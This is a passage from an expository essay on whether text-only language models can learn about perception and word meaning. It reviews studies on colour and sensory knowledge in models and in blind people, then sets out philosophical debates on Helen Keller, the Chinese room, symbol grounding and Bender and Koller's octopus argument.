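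The other pairs score 0.15 for orange and green, −0.02 for green and blue, −0.65 for red and blue, and −0.81 for orange and blue. Adjacent colours in the sequence red, orange, green, blue always score higher than non-adjacent ones. A program could therefore put these four words in rainbow order without any information about light. However, invented counts can be made to give any result, and real writing may not show this pattern.

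Language model training exploits the same kind of pattern over much longer stretches of text, though the models don't store tables like these. Two studies summarised in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (Wang, Isola and Cheung, 2025) gave early evidence that real text contains enough of this pattern for models to learn something about the perceptible world. Abdou and colleagues (2021) found that the arrangement of colour words inside language models resembles the way people perceive the colours. Patel and Pavlick (2022) found that text-only models could generalise spatial terms such as "left" and "right" well enough to reason about navigation. More recently, *Large Language Models Estimate Fine-Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* (Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues, first circulated in 2024, journal version 2026) extended this work to the colours that people associate with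 concrete and abstract words.

### White elephants and Red Lion Hotels

Kim, Elli and Bedny concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from its kind. This started a dispute in 2019 over whether word statistics could explain the results instead.

Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan, in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, used programs that learn word vectors by predicting which words surround other words, and that have no mechanism for drawing inferences. To test what the programs had learned about sharks, for example, the researchers measured whether the vector for "shark" was closer to the one for "skin" or the one for "feathers". The similarities between animal words correlated with people's judgements of shape, skin texture and colour, though the programs had learned much less about colour than shape. The vectors also reflected which animals are biologically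 related, and Lewis and colleagues argued that blind people might learn these relationships from word patterns too.

They did the same for verbs like "twinkle" and "flare". The programs' similarities correlated at 0.63 with blind people's ratings and 0.59 with sighted people's. That is impressive for such simple programs, but blind and sighted people's ratings correlated at 0.90 with each other.

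Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Inference is key to learning appearance from language*, replied that they had never doubted that blind people learn from language and were asking how they do it. On every property, blind and sighted people agreed with each other more than with the program, which made mistakes that no person made, such as assigning feathers to goldfish. Kim and colleagues also noticed that the program predicted blind people's colour judgements better than sighted people's.

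In *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) questioned the assumption that sighted people say what colour animals are. They counted how often colours were mentioned with each of the original study's 30 animals in 750 million words of film and television subtitles. For 23 of the animals, the colour mentioned most often was not its usual one, and only a quarter of all the colour mentions were right. People mention an elephant's colour when it is white because listeners already expect grey. On this view, blind people might still learn mainly from descriptions, and do badly on colour because the descriptions are unhelpful.

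The second reply, Kim, Elli and Bedny's *Language, but not co-occurrence statistics, is useful for learning animal appearance* (2019), used the same counts to argue that blind people don't learn animals' colours simply by tracking which words occur together. The colours paired with animals in the subtitles came from names like the Pink Panther and the Red Lion Hotel, but blind participants were still more likely to give an animal's usual colour. Someone who hears "this crow is white" can infer that most crows are not white.

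This is a good argument against raw counting but a weaker one against word statistics in general. *Visual experience modulates the sensitivity to the distributional history of words* points out that a program that does no explicit inference can still contain inferred knowledge absorbed from patterns in text. As Ostarek and colleagues argued, it is also hard to see how blind people could learn that a flamingo is a bird except through language.

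Larger models seem to avoid the white-elephant problem. Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2025) found in *Learning about color from language* that some modest-sized language models give "green" as the colour of a banana, apparently because people mention green bananas more often than yellow ones. GPT-4 answers "brown" for aardvarks and "pink" for axolotls, a kind of salamander. A large enough body of training text probably includes a plain description of almost any animal, so the model can recall what a blind person has to infer.

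Word statistics also capture some senses much better than others. *Identifying and Interpreting Non-Aligned Human Conceptual Representations Using Language Modeling* (Bao and Hasson, 2024) compared GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, with the verb ratings that Bedny and her colleagues had collected. The correlation with blind people's ratings was 0.56 for verbs of seeing and 0.64 for verbs of light, but only 0.13 for verbs of touch and 0.10 for sounds made by objects, such as "buzz" and "beep". Correlations with sighted people's ratings were similarly low for touch and sound. When Bao and Hasson kept only the parts of the vectors that most improved the match, the correlation for touch rose to 0.40, even on verbs that hadn't been used to choose those parts. The text had therefore contained more information about touch than the comparison using full vectors showed.

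### How many colours a painkiller has

Memorised descriptions help less with a question that people rarely discuss. For *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 adults blind from birth and 59 sighted adults how many colours various manufactured objects were likely to have. The 60 objects were arranged in 30 pairs. The two objects in a pair had similar shapes, but being colourful would help only one of them do its job. A fairy tale book was paired with an instruction manual, for example, and fruit candies with mild painkillers. Twenty other sighted people rated how useful many colours would be for each object, and their ratings confirmed the researchers' division.

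Participants could answer with any number, so the researchers rescaled the answers to make people who always gave high numbers comparable with people who always gave low ones. They used 40 of the sighted participants as a reference group and compared it with the other 19 sighted participants, the blind participants, and GPT-4. GPT-4 received the same questions, one object at a time.

| Comparison | Correlation of judgements on all 60 objects | Correlation of differences within the 30 pairs |
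|---|---|---|
| Sighted people with other sighted people | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Blind people with sighted people | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4 with blind people | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 with sighted people | 0.50 | 0.23 (not statistically reliable) |

The first column averages individual participants' correlations and the second compares whole groups, so figures are comparable only within a column. In the first column, both human groups agree more with the sighted reference group than with GPT-4. Blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 all gave more colours to the objects that benefit from them, by about the same margin.

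The second column shows a test of finer knowledge. Subtracting the number of colours in a manual from the number in a fairy tale book removes what they share as books and leaves the effect of their different purposes. Here GPT-4's answers followed blind people's but not reliably sighted people's. A likely reason is that sighted people partly remember particular books and pills, whereas blind people and GPT-4 have to rely on what others have said about such objects and on what they are for.

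The difference between 0.60 and 0.23 is uncertain. Hauptman and colleagues report no direct test of it, and with only 30 pairs, the usual margin of error runs from about 0.3 to 0.8 for the first figure and from about −0.1 to 0.5 for the second.

The explanations fit this reading fairly well. A sighted participant said of fairy tale books that "the ones we own are colorful", while a blind participant said that colours grab a child's attention. GPT-4 likewise answered that illustrations make the stories more engaging. But it began its answer about instruction manuals with "Most I've seen", a phrase it can only have learned from people who had seen some. Keller's critics similarly objected that she described sights she knew only from other people's words.

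GPT-4 also made one very odd estimate. Its figure for how many colours scrapbooking tape comes in was almost five standard deviations above its own average, while blind and sighted people both put the tape near the middle. Hauptman and colleagues think that blind people reason from an understanding of why makers colour things as they do. They leave open whether GPT-4 reasons in a similar way or makes up for lacking that understanding with an enormous memory.

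### Flowers, pasta and the torso

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, asked simpler questions about far more words, using about 4,400 English words that people had already rated in two large surveys. In one survey, 829 people rated words for qualities such as pleasantness, excitement, size and how easy they are to imagine. In the other, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience each thing through six senses, including sensations from inside the body, and through actions with five parts of the body.

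The researchers gave the same instructions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI and to PaLM and Gemini from Google. The first responses were disclaimers that the models had no body and could not experience anything. The researchers therefore changed the question to how far "human beings" experience each thing, so the answers measure knowledge of human experience.

The models did best on ratings with no direct connection to the senses. For pleasantness, GPT-3.5's ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the human average and GPT-4's 0.93. But people disagree with each other too, so Xu and colleagues also checked whether a model agreed with individual people as well as those people agreed with one another. Each model had one chance per quality:

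| Type of rating | Comparisons | Model agreed with people about as well as people did with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensory, such as pleasantness | 28 | 16 |
| Sensory, such as smell | 24 | 4 |
| Motor, such as use of the hands | 20 | 2 |

All six successes on sensory and motor ratings were GPT-4's.

Two words can be similar on one rating and differ on others. "Pasta" and "roses" might both score highly for smell, but pasta is more like noodles when taste and appearance count as well. Xu and colleagues therefore also compared the models with people on the whole pattern of similarities among words. For the OpenAI models, agreement with people was slightly lower for the senses than for non-sensory qualities, and much lower for movement. For the Google models, agreement was much lower for both the senses and movement, with no reliable difference between the two. On this measure, only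 the OpenAI models support the finding that movement is hardest.

Xu and colleagues suggest that people seldom describe their movements, or that knowledge of movement depends more on having a body. The first explanation is plausible, since few writers mention what their torso does when they pick a flower. Research on how objects can be used suggests that text contains some of this knowledge. According to *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks*, Glenberg and Robertson found that people could tell workable unusual uses, such as drying oneself with a shirt, from unworkable ones, but an older measure based on word statistics did not separate them. Jones and colleagues later found that word probabilities from newer models such as GPT-3 partly tracked the difference.

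### Whether GPT-4 had seen pictures

GPT-4 is the best model in Xu's study and the only one in Hauptman's. Hauptman and colleagues call the version they used text-only, but Xu and colleagues say that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on images as well as text. A version that accepts only text may still have learned from images, and OpenAI has released too little about the training for outsiders to check.

If Xu and colleagues are right, GPT-4 may have learned about fairy tale books from pictures of them, so Hauptman's study does not show that a model can estimate colourfulness from text alone. This does not affect the results for the blind participants. It would be odd, though, for a model that had learned from pictures to match blind people's finer judgements better than sighted people's.

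If Hauptman and colleagues are right that GPT-4 was text-only, that weakens Xu and colleagues' second conclusion, that training on images brings models closer to people. Xu's group compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, and Gemini with PaLM, and found that the newer model had improved most on qualities connected with vision. The strength of that connection explained 70 per cent of the variation in improvement between the OpenAI models, but only 26 per cent between the Google models. If GPT-4 was text-only, images could not explain the stronger result, and a text-only model would have come close to people on several sensory ratings. The finding that models agree with people less on sensory ratings than on non-sensory ones would still hold, because GPT-3.5 and PaLM show it too.

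Xu's figures suggest that even if GPT-4 trained on pictures, they don't fully explain its improvement over GPT-3.5. One measure is the gap, in standard deviations, between how well a model agrees with individual people and how well people agree with each other. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, this gap shrank from 2.79 to 0.05 for taste and from 2.26 to 0.30 for smell. Photographs have no taste or smell, so much of this improvement probably came from more text or better training. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, did about as well as GPT-4. Its results are better evidence of what a model can learn from words than GPT-4's, whether or not GPT-4 trained on pictures.

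### Adding pictures to the same model

A fairer test of visual training compares one model before and after a developer trains it on images. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) included this comparison in their study of 30 models, *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*. They wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions that people can answer by imagining the situation, such as whether frying fish is louder than steaming it, which fruit has the roughest skin, and which way the opening of a "7" faces after someone turns it.

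In four matched pairs of models, the version with visual training always scored higher, but only by 1.6 to 3.4 percentage points, with an average of 2.3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best overall score, 69 per cent, compared with 86 per cent for a group of graduate students. On visual questions, the text-only Qwen-Max scored highest of the models, with 61 per cent, while its counterpart with visual training, Qwen-VL-Max, scored 55 per cent.

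Surprisingly, the models did worst on questions about vision. On questions about sound, touch, taste and smell, Qwen-Max scored 88 per cent, the same as the students. Xu's low scores for sensory ratings come from a different task, so they don't necessarily conflict with this result. People often write that pineapples are rough, but they rarely write down how strongly they experience a pineapple by touch on a scale from 0 to 5.

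The visual questions were hard mainly because many of them required spatial reasoning. Models did worst on turning or cutting letters and numbers, on the positions of body parts, and on folding shapes, and did better on colour. No model correctly identified which way the lower half of a "3" opens after someone cuts it across the middle. Yang and colleagues think that captioned pictures teach a model what things look like but not what happens when they move. Their models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may score higher. The small gain from pictures is more informative than the scores, though it applies only to the kind of visual training those models received.

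More recent evidence suggests that models with visual training can still rely heavily on text. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model*, gave six such models pictures and text that contradicted each other. The models shifted towards the more reliable source, but only 11 to 82 per cent as far as an ideal observer would, and many of their answers copied the text.

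### The look and sound of words

Words are themselves things people see and hear. *Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language* (Lee and Lim, 2024) used the H-Test to examine whether models could detect a word's appearance or sound. A model received up to 50 example phrases in two groups and had to sort new ones without being told the rule. In one task, each phrase in the first group had a stray capital letter. In others, the phrases in that group rhymed, read the same backwards, or ended with a punctuation mark.

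Six leading models of the time averaged between 45 and 60 per cent, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Neither more examples nor a larger model of the same family reliably helped, and step-by-step reasoning often made things worse. On the punctuation task, one model wrote several sentences about the peaceful setting of a park. Claude 2 did much better on rhymes, at 77.5 per cent. GPT-4 scored over 80 per cent at first, but the researchers could not repeat this a few weeks later. GPT-4o then reached a similar level, which they could not explain.

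Lee and Lim may be wrong to compare the models to Mary in her black-and-white room. Keller felt every letter of a word in her palm, but a model usually receives a common word as a single token, which doesn't show how the word is spelled or sounds. The models' poor scores on the H-Test therefore reflect how developers feed text to models more than what text can teach. The scores are also hard to reconcile with Bender and Koller's view that language models have only the form of language, because the models lacked part of that form.

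### Asking a text-only model to "see"

A model's ordinary answers may not reveal everything it has learned about appearance. Wang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3, a family of text-only models, and compared it with a second model trained only on images. They used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. The comparison went like this:

1. Qwen3 read a caption and continued it for 128 tokens, and the researchers averaged its internal vectors into one.
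2. The image model turned the matching picture into a vector of its own.
3. For each item, the researchers listed its nearest neighbours among the other captions according to Qwen3, and among the other pictures according to the image model.
4. The score was the share of neighbours that appeared on both lists.

Instructing Qwen3 to imagine seeing what the caption described raised the score. Instructing it to imagine hearing the same thing brought it closer to a model trained only on sounds and further from the image model.

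One caption named nasi goreng Pattaya, a dish of fried rice in an omelette. Without the instruction, Qwen3 wrote about where the dish came from, and the caption's neighbours included a Sri Lankan lizard and a cultural centre in South Korea. With the instruction, Qwen3 described the rice, egg and toppings, and the neighbours included spaghetti and filled pancakes, as they did for the image model.

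Adding random visual words to the captions lowered the score, so the instruction must have helped by adding details that suited the scene. The practical benefit was small. A Qwen3 model answering questions about pictures from captions alone improved from 64.8 to 67.1 per cent. But the experiment is a reason to treat Xu's ratings as a lower limit, since a model that gives a single number cannot describe the thing first.

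The comparison builds on a broader finding by Huh and colleagues (2024) that as language models and image models become more capable, they grow more alike in which items they place close together and which far apart. Huh and colleagues' explanation, the Platonic representation hypothesis, is that text and pictures are both products of the same world, so models that learn enough from either end up with similar representations of it. Wang and colleagues' results fit this hypothesis, because larger versions of Qwen3 matched the image and sound models more closely.

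However, people choose what to photograph as well as what to write about, so the maps could partly reflect shared human interests. Xie and Alanwar point out that a map of similarities leaves out what the things on it are like. Whether such a map makes the model's words refer to anything is a separate question.

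## Whether Helen Keller's case answers the Chinese room argument

A text-only model's correct answers about colours or smells do not count against Searle's argument, because he already granted that the man in the room gives perfect answers. A reply to Searle has to explain how handling symbols could become understanding them.

In *How Helen Keller used syntactic semantics to escape from a Chinese Room* (2007), the computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport argues that Keller began by copying finger movements that meant nothing to her, much as Searle copies out Chinese, and came to understand them by a process that a computer could also carry out. The philosopher Jason Ford and the cognitive scientist Cem Bozşahin have disputed the comparison, and Rapaport has replied to both.

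### Rapaport's three theses

Rapaport calls his theory "syntactic semantics". It relies on an old definition, according to which syntax is about relations within one set of things and semantics is about relations between two sets. Grammar relates words to other words, so it is syntax. Meaning relates words to something else, so it is semantics. The theory has three theses:

1. People deal directly only with what is inside their heads. When water runs over Keller's hand, nerve signals reach her brain, but the water stays outside.
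2. Words reach the brain as nerve signals too. Her representations of words and of things therefore belong to one set, and the links between them are relations within that set. By definition these links are syntax, which computers can handle.
3. People understand one thing in terms of another that they already understand. This can't go on for ever, so there must be something they understand only through how its own parts relate to each other. That is also syntax.

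A small example shows how the second thesis works. Let W be Keller's representations of two spelled words, and T her representations of two things:

W = {"water", "mug"}

T = {feel of water, feel of mug}

Naming is then a set of pairs:

N = {("water", feel of water), ("mug", feel of mug)}

Each pair has one member in W and one in T, so N is semantic. But N also relates members of the combined set W ∪ T to each other, so it is syntactic as well. Rapaport concludes that a computer could understand a language just by handling symbols, as long as some of its symbols serve as words and others as things.

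### What Keller added at the well house

Rapaport uses a program called SNePS to describe what changed when Sullivan spelled "water" at the pump. SNePS stores the knowledge of an imaginary thinker, whom Rapaport's research group calls Cassie, as a network of points joined by labelled arrows. If arrows labelled "name" and "object" connect the word "water" with Cassie's concept of water, she can use the word but can't say that it is a name, because she can only express beliefs about points, not arrows.

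Rapaport thinks that during her first month with Sullivan, Keller could link spellings with things but did not yet have the idea of a name. For example, Sullivan taught her "cake" one day and "card" soon afterwards. When Keller began to spell "card", she stopped after "c-a", made her sign for eating, and pushed Sullivan towards the door to fetch some cake. Rapaport argues that at the well house Keller became able to think about the link itself, and so gained the idea of a name. She could then think that "water" was the name of water, and ask what the name of the trellis was.

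This reading fits Sullivan's letters better than the usual story does, because it allows Keller to have known the word "water" before that day. It fits less well with Keller's earlier requests for the names of parts of her body, since a child who asks for names presumably has some idea of what a name is. Rapaport suggests that when she asked about water that morning, she may have wanted the word for washing, but he has no similar explanation for the earlier requests. He also designed Cassie's networks by hand and left the task of getting Cassie to learn them to future research. The networks describe what Keller might have ended up with, but they don't show that a computer could learn them by itself.

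Rapaport compares his account with a theory of the psychologist Herbert Terrace, who argued that apes use signs to get things, while children also name things just to share what they have noticed. Keller's question about the trellis is a good example of such sharing, because she didn't want the trellis for anything. Rapaport grants that Searle's description of the room leaves out any intention to communicate. But he thinks programmers could supply one, and gives the example of a program that asks for more information when it has too little to settle on a definition.

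He also points out a large difference between Keller and the man in the room, who is fluent from the start. Keller could not have held a conversation before the well house, and her fluency and understanding grew together. Unless her critics were right about words like "crimson", she was never in the condition Searle describes, answering perfectly without understanding anything.

### Ford's two sets

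Ford replied to Rapaport in *Helen Keller Was Never in a Chinese Room*. *Yes, She Was!* (Rapaport 2010) quotes Ford's main arguments and responds to them. Ford thinks Rapaport and Searle mean different things by "syntax". Searle means handling symbols by rules that don't depend on the symbols' meanings, whereas Rapaport means any relation among the members of a single set. Rapaport could therefore be right that his kind of syntax is enough for meaning without contradicting Searle.

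Rapaport answers that his definition of syntax is broader and includes Searle's. That doesn't help him much, because showing that some syntax in the broad sense produces meaning does not show that Searle's narrow kind does. The broad definition also excludes nothing, since anyone can combine any two sets. If we put the streets of London and the lines on a map of the city into one set, the relation between the map and the city counts as syntax, but someone who has only the map is no closer to seeing the streets. Rapaport accepts something close to this when he writes that, from God's perspective, the relations between words and things in the world would be both semantic and syntactic.

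Ford's other objection doesn't depend on definitions. He describes two sets, one of Searle's experiences and one of Chinese characters. Searle has memories of trees, but he never receives the character for "tree" together with a tree, so he has no way to connect the two sets. Keller could connect hers because she felt the water while Sullivan spelled the word. In terms of the earlier example, Searle has both W and T but no way to find the pairs in N.

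Ford may be overstating this. With enough Chinese text and time, Searle might notice that certain characters occur together the way trees, leaves and birds do in his experience, and work out what some of them stand for, as a cryptologist would. Rapaport gives a modest example from his use of library catalogue numbers. He worked out, without being taught, that the first letter gives a book's subject and that a later letter is usually the author's initial. But he had the books in front of him as well as the numbers. A text-only model is worse off here than either man, because it has no experience of trees or books to match its words against.

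Rapaport answers that the man in the room "should not be limited to linguistic input" and should also receive pictures, touches and smells, some of them at the same time as the matching characters. This is a version of what Searle called the robot reply, the idea that a computer would understand if it controlled a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle had answered that the camera would only send the man more symbols. Rapaport thinks Searle had a strange idea of computer vision, because Searle once described a vision system that prints a sentence saying that a car is coming. A real system would work with something like a grid of colour values, coded quite differently from words, and would move out of the car's way.

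This is a good criticism of Searle's example, but making it means accepting Ford's main point, that Keller was never in a room like Searle's original one, where only Chinese writing comes in. She had been handling objects for more than six years before Sullivan arrived. Her case therefore cannot show that symbols alone are enough for understanding, and it supports Rapaport's argument only if the robot reply already works.

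### Where the meaning of a touch comes from

Ford argued that a robot's sensors would have to give it experience that is already meaningful before any program processes it. Rapaport asks where that meaning would come from. Searle's answer was that brains have the right biological powers to produce understanding. Rapaport calls this circular or empty, with some justification, because Searle did not say which powers these are. Rapaport's own answer is that signals gain meaning by being linked to other signals, which is what Searle denied. Both answers explain Keller's understanding by assuming the point in dispute, and her case can't decide between them because she had both a living brain and many linked signals.

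Rapaport does weaken Searle's argument in another way. Many of Searle's critics hold that the whole system, the man plus his rulebook, might understand Chinese even if the man does not. Searle replied that he could memorise the rulebook and still not understand Chinese. Rapaport compares this reply to sticking a pin into someone else, feeling no pain, and concluding that the other person doesn't feel any either. If Rapaport is right, Searle's ignorance of Chinese does not prove that the system fails to understand it, though it doesn't follow that the system does.

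Rapaport's theory also bears on Keller's colour words. Another critic, Neal Jahren, had described a network in which "red" gets its meaning from links to "colour", "apple" and so on. Rapaport objected that this leaves out a crucial link, to a point that represents the sensation of redness. Unless her first nineteen months had left some trace of that sensation, Keller's network had no such point, so even on Rapaport's theory her word "red" lacked something that a sighted person's has. A text-only model lacks such a link for every word for something people perceive.

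### Bozşahin's question

In *Computers Are Syntax All the Way Down*, Rapaport (2018) replies to Bozşahin's argument that computers need some basic elements that are not syntax. Bozşahin also asked how Keller could have known that what Sullivan did to one of her hands was a word and what happened to the other was its meaning. If only formal symbols could enter her room, nothing would have marked one set of signals as words and the other as things.

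Rapaport agrees that nothing in the signals themselves marked the spelling as the word for water. Both the spelling and the water reached Keller's brain as nerve firings, and they differed only in that one acted as the word and the other as what it stood for. This describes the difference without explaining how Keller discovered it. Her earlier lessons suggest a better explanation. For a month she had felt certain movements come only from a person's fingers, in the same order each time, and had noticed that they went with cake or a doll. She was also already using her own signs to ask for things.

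A hearing child hears the word "water" and feels or sees the water, but Keller received both the word and the water through touch. Her case therefore shows that one sense can be enough to learn which signals are words and which are things. A text-only model also has a single channel, but it receives only words through that channel.

Bozşahin also objected that Keller could only have worked out meanings for herself if she already knew where to start. Rapaport says she started from water, which she understood because of her experiences with it. To explain how she understood those experiences, he appeals to his third thesis, that a person understands the most basic things through their relations to everything else she knows. Bozşahin thinks the chain of explanations has to end in something other than syntax. Both accept that Keller's understanding of the word "water" began with feeling water,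 but they disagree about what to call that feeling.

### Learning the rest from definitions

Harnad takes a position between Searle and Rapaport. He accepts the Chinese room argument against a program that only exchanges text, but not against a robot. The same program can run on any hardware, so Searle can carry it out by hand and report that he understands nothing. He cannot do that for a robot's sensors and limbs, because sensing and moving are physical processes that following rules on paper can't replace. This is a stronger defence of the robot reply than Rapaport's because it explains, without changing what "syntax" means, why adding sensors makes a difference. Harnad leaves open whether such a robot would have any feeling of understanding.

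Harnad is mainly interested in how few words people need to learn by direct contact. His earlier paper, *On the Virtues of Theft Over Honest Toil* (1996), compares learning from words to theft. In this comparison, a castaway who hears from a companion which mushrooms are safe has stolen knowledge that another castaway earns by trial and error.

Dictionaries offer a way to measure how much of a vocabulary can be learned from definitions alone. In a 2016 study that Harnad summarises, he and his co-workers treated a dictionary as a network, with an arrow from each word to every word that it helps to define. They counted only nouns, verbs and adjectives, because words like "if" have uses but don't refer to anything. Then they looked for the smallest set of words from which a reader could learn all the others through definitions.

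An invented dictionary of nine words shows how this works:

| Word | Definition | Words the reader must already know |
|---|---|---|
| hot | not cold | cold |
| cold | not hot | hot |
| water | wet, like rain | wet, rain |
| rain | water from above | water |
| wet | with water on it | water |
| steam | water when very hot | water, hot |
| ice | water when very cold | water, cold |
| snow | rain when very cold | rain, cold |
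| sleet | snow with rain in it | snow, rain |

A reader who knows none of these words can't get started, because every definition uses other words from the list. The smallest grounding set can be found like this:

1. Remove every word that no other definition uses. "Steam", "ice" and "sleet" go first. With "sleet" gone, no definition uses "snow", so it goes too. The five words left are "hot", "cold", "water", "rain" and "wet". Harnad calls this part of a dictionary its Kernel.
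2. Find the loops, in which words define each other. "Hot" and "cold" form one loop, "water" and "rain" form another, and so do "water" and "wet".
3. Choose the fewest words that break every loop. "Water" breaks two of them, and either "hot" or "cold" breaks the third. One word would not be enough, because no word belongs to all three loops. The smallest sets are therefore "water" with "hot", and "water" with "cold".
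4. Check that the rest follow. Someone who has learned "water" and "hot" by touch can learn "cold", "rain", "wet" and "steam" from their definitions, then "ice" and "snow", and finally "sleet".

"Rain", "wet" and "hot" would also work, but that set has three words. Mathematicians call the task of finding the fewest points that break every loop in a network the minimum feedback vertex set problem.

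The Kernel makes up about a tenth of the words in real dictionaries. The roughly 1,000 words that Harnad and his colleagues found to be enough are one of these smallest sets. The same dictionary has many others, all inside the Kernel. People tend to use Kernel words more often and learn them younger, though Harnad describes the correlation as mild.

Keller knew 625 words within six months of Sullivan's arrival. Nobody seems to have checked how much of a dictionary she could have learned from those words. Harnad would not expect any learner to manage with only the smallest set of words that could define the rest, because lexicographers write for adults and children learn to sort many kinds of things before they can name them. Keller fits this well, since she could fold and sort the clean laundry by the age of five.

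Her lessons also suggest that direct contact may help in teaching some of the words Harnad leaves out. Sullivan taught her prepositions by having her stand on a chair or in a wardrobe. Keller also built sentences out of raised labels. She pinned "girl" to herself, put "is", "in" and "wardrobe" on the wardrobe, and climbed inside. She learned "in" by physically going inside something, though she could perhaps have learned it just from how people use it.

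The dictionary study measures how many words a learner must already know to learn the rest from definitions, so it can't show that a text-only model fails to understand. Harnad separately claims that those initial words must be learned by direct contact with the things they name, arguing that definitions alone are circular.

A circle of definitions can still contain information. In the invented dictionary, "hot" and "cold" define each other, but they are not interchangeable, because "snow" depends on "cold" and no word depends on "hot" in the same way. A reader who knew the weather but no English might use patterns like this to work out which word was which. Ordinary writing contains far more of these patterns than a dictionary, and a model can use them to learn how words relate, but unlike that reader, it has no experience of weather to match the words to.

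### Why both sides can claim Keller

Keller's case supports Rapaport because she received words and things through the same sense and learned to connect them. It also supports Harnad, because her first words were for things she could touch, and she later learned thousands more from other words. Both accounts describe the same events, so no fact about her lessons could prove either one wrong.

Rapaport and Harnad can also describe a computer's learning differently. Rapaport's group gave a program sentences about a "brachet" from Malory's tales of King Arthur, in which the animal bites a deer, bays, and is carried off by a knight. They also gave it background knowledge, such as that only hounds bay and that people only want valuable things. The program concluded that a brachet is a small, white, valuable dog that can bite, bay and hunt. It missed only that brachets hunt by scent, which the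 Oxford English Dictionary includes in its definition. For Rapaport, this is understanding through syntax. For Harnad, a reader who has met dogs could learn what a brachet is this way, but the program has only connected one more word to words like "hound", and it has no direct contact with hounds either.

Harnad and Rapaport use different terms, but both think that a computer with sensors could in principle learn a language as Keller did, and by 2010 Rapaport was insisting on input other than words. They differ more clearly over a learner that has only words, such as a text-only model or one of the thinkers without senses that Chalmers discusses. Harnad says that such a learner understands nothing. Rapaport's third thesis allows a different answer, because it doesn't require the most basic things a person understands to be sensations. He mentions that, growing up in New York, he got his idea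 of a rabbit from the word and from pictures, long before he met a real one. But he had seen pictures and had touched other animals, or at least other things, so his example doesn't show that words alone would have been enough.

Keller differed from a text-only model in so many ways that her success cannot show which of them mattered. Sullivan thought that a child needs something to say before she can learn to say it. A model's training doesn't provide something to say, but it does provide far more text than Keller could have received. If someone had spelled into her hand at 50 words a minute for eight hours every day for fifty years, she would have received about 440 million words. GPT-3's training text was several hundred times larger.

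| | Keller when Sullivan taught her | A text-only model in training |
|---|---|---|
| Touch, smell and taste | All three, with touch carrying both words and things | None |
| Earlier sight and hearing | Nineteen months of each | None |
| Needs | Hunger, thirst, affection and curiosity | None that its words could help to meet, only a score to improve |
| Action | Could fetch a doll, hold a mug or climb into a wardrobe | Can only produce text |
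| Signs before words | Many home signs that her family understood | None |
| A teacher who responds | Sullivan, who named what Keller was touching and answered her questions | None at first, then people or other models that rate its answers |
| Amount of language | Tens of words a minute at most when someone spelled to her | Hundreds of billions of words |
| Sources of language | At first, mostly one teacher | An enormous number of writers, most of whom could see and hear |

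## Whether text alone can fix what words refer to

Helen Keller could match words with things because she could touch both. A text-only model receives only the words. If the words mean anything when the model uses them, their meaning has to come from patterns in the text or from the text's history, including who wrote it. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued for each view.

### The octopus argument step by step

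Bender and Koller's story of the octopus that taps a telegraph cable and impersonates an islander illustrates an argument with four steps:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language, namely what speakers intend to convey.
2. A language model's training data contain only expressions.
3. Nobody can learn a relation by seeing only one side of it.
4. A language model therefore can't learn meaning, and a sensitive enough test would show this.

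Bender and Koller's prediction about tests has held up worse than the rest of their argument. They expected the octopus to fail when the conversation turned to objects it had never perceived. In 2023, Coelho Mollo and Millière noted that language models often gave plausible answers to such questions, and they retold the story with an octopus that the islanders might never detect. But good answers don't refute the rest of the argument, just as they don't refute Searle's.

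Other critics reject Bender and Koller's definition of meaning. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that philosophers distinguish what an expression means on any occasion from what a speaker intends by it on one occasion. "It's cold in here" is about temperature, but the speaker may want someone to shut the window. Bender and Koller define meaning by the speaker's intention, which is harder to get from text. The philosopher Reto Gubelmann goes further and argues that the grounding problem arises only if one assumes a questionable theory of meaning. In his view, words have meaning because a community uses them according to shared norms, so there is no separate link to the world that a model could lack.

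This approach works best for words that don't stand for things, such as "and". Anyone who accepts "A and B" should accept A, and anyone who accepts both A and B should accept "A and B". A model that follows these rules arguably means "and" by "and". Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, object that an electronic circuit can follow the same pattern with high and low voltages without meaning anything. Following the pattern amounts to meaning "and" only if it joins statements that can be true or false, so whether a model means "and" depends on whether words like "coconut" mean anything when it uses them.

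Anders Søgaard disputes the third step. He thinks relations between words mirror relations between things closely enough for a learner to work out which word goes with which thing. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, his evidence is that a model's vectors have nearly the same arrangement as the vectors for other languages and as perceptual and physical spaces. For example, models' vectors for colour words are arranged roughly like the colours people perceive.

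But the relations between words can fit the world in more than one way. Suppose a learner knows only that "north" is opposite "south", "east" is opposite "west", and the two pairs cross. "North" could name any of four directions, which settles "south", and "east" could then name either of the remaining two. The words therefore fit a compass in eight ways, and only one is right. Søgaard's best reply is that further facts, such as where the sun rises, rule out the wrong fits, and a whole language might have only one good fit. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that mappings between two sets are so easy to find that a mapping alone can't make one set represent the other. Finding the right fit also requires access to both the words and the world, and the octopus has access only to the words.

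That leaves the second step, that the training data contain only expressions. Bender and Koller discussed a possible exception themselves. Their imagined model that learns Java from source code alone would come across unit tests, short pieces of code that check whether other code works. A test might set x to 3 and then assert that x equals 3. Programmers usually expect their assertions to hold, so these lines are some evidence of what the code does. An ordinary sentence like "this cat is the cat that Mary owns" could help a learner of English in the same way.

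### What assertions can and cannot teach

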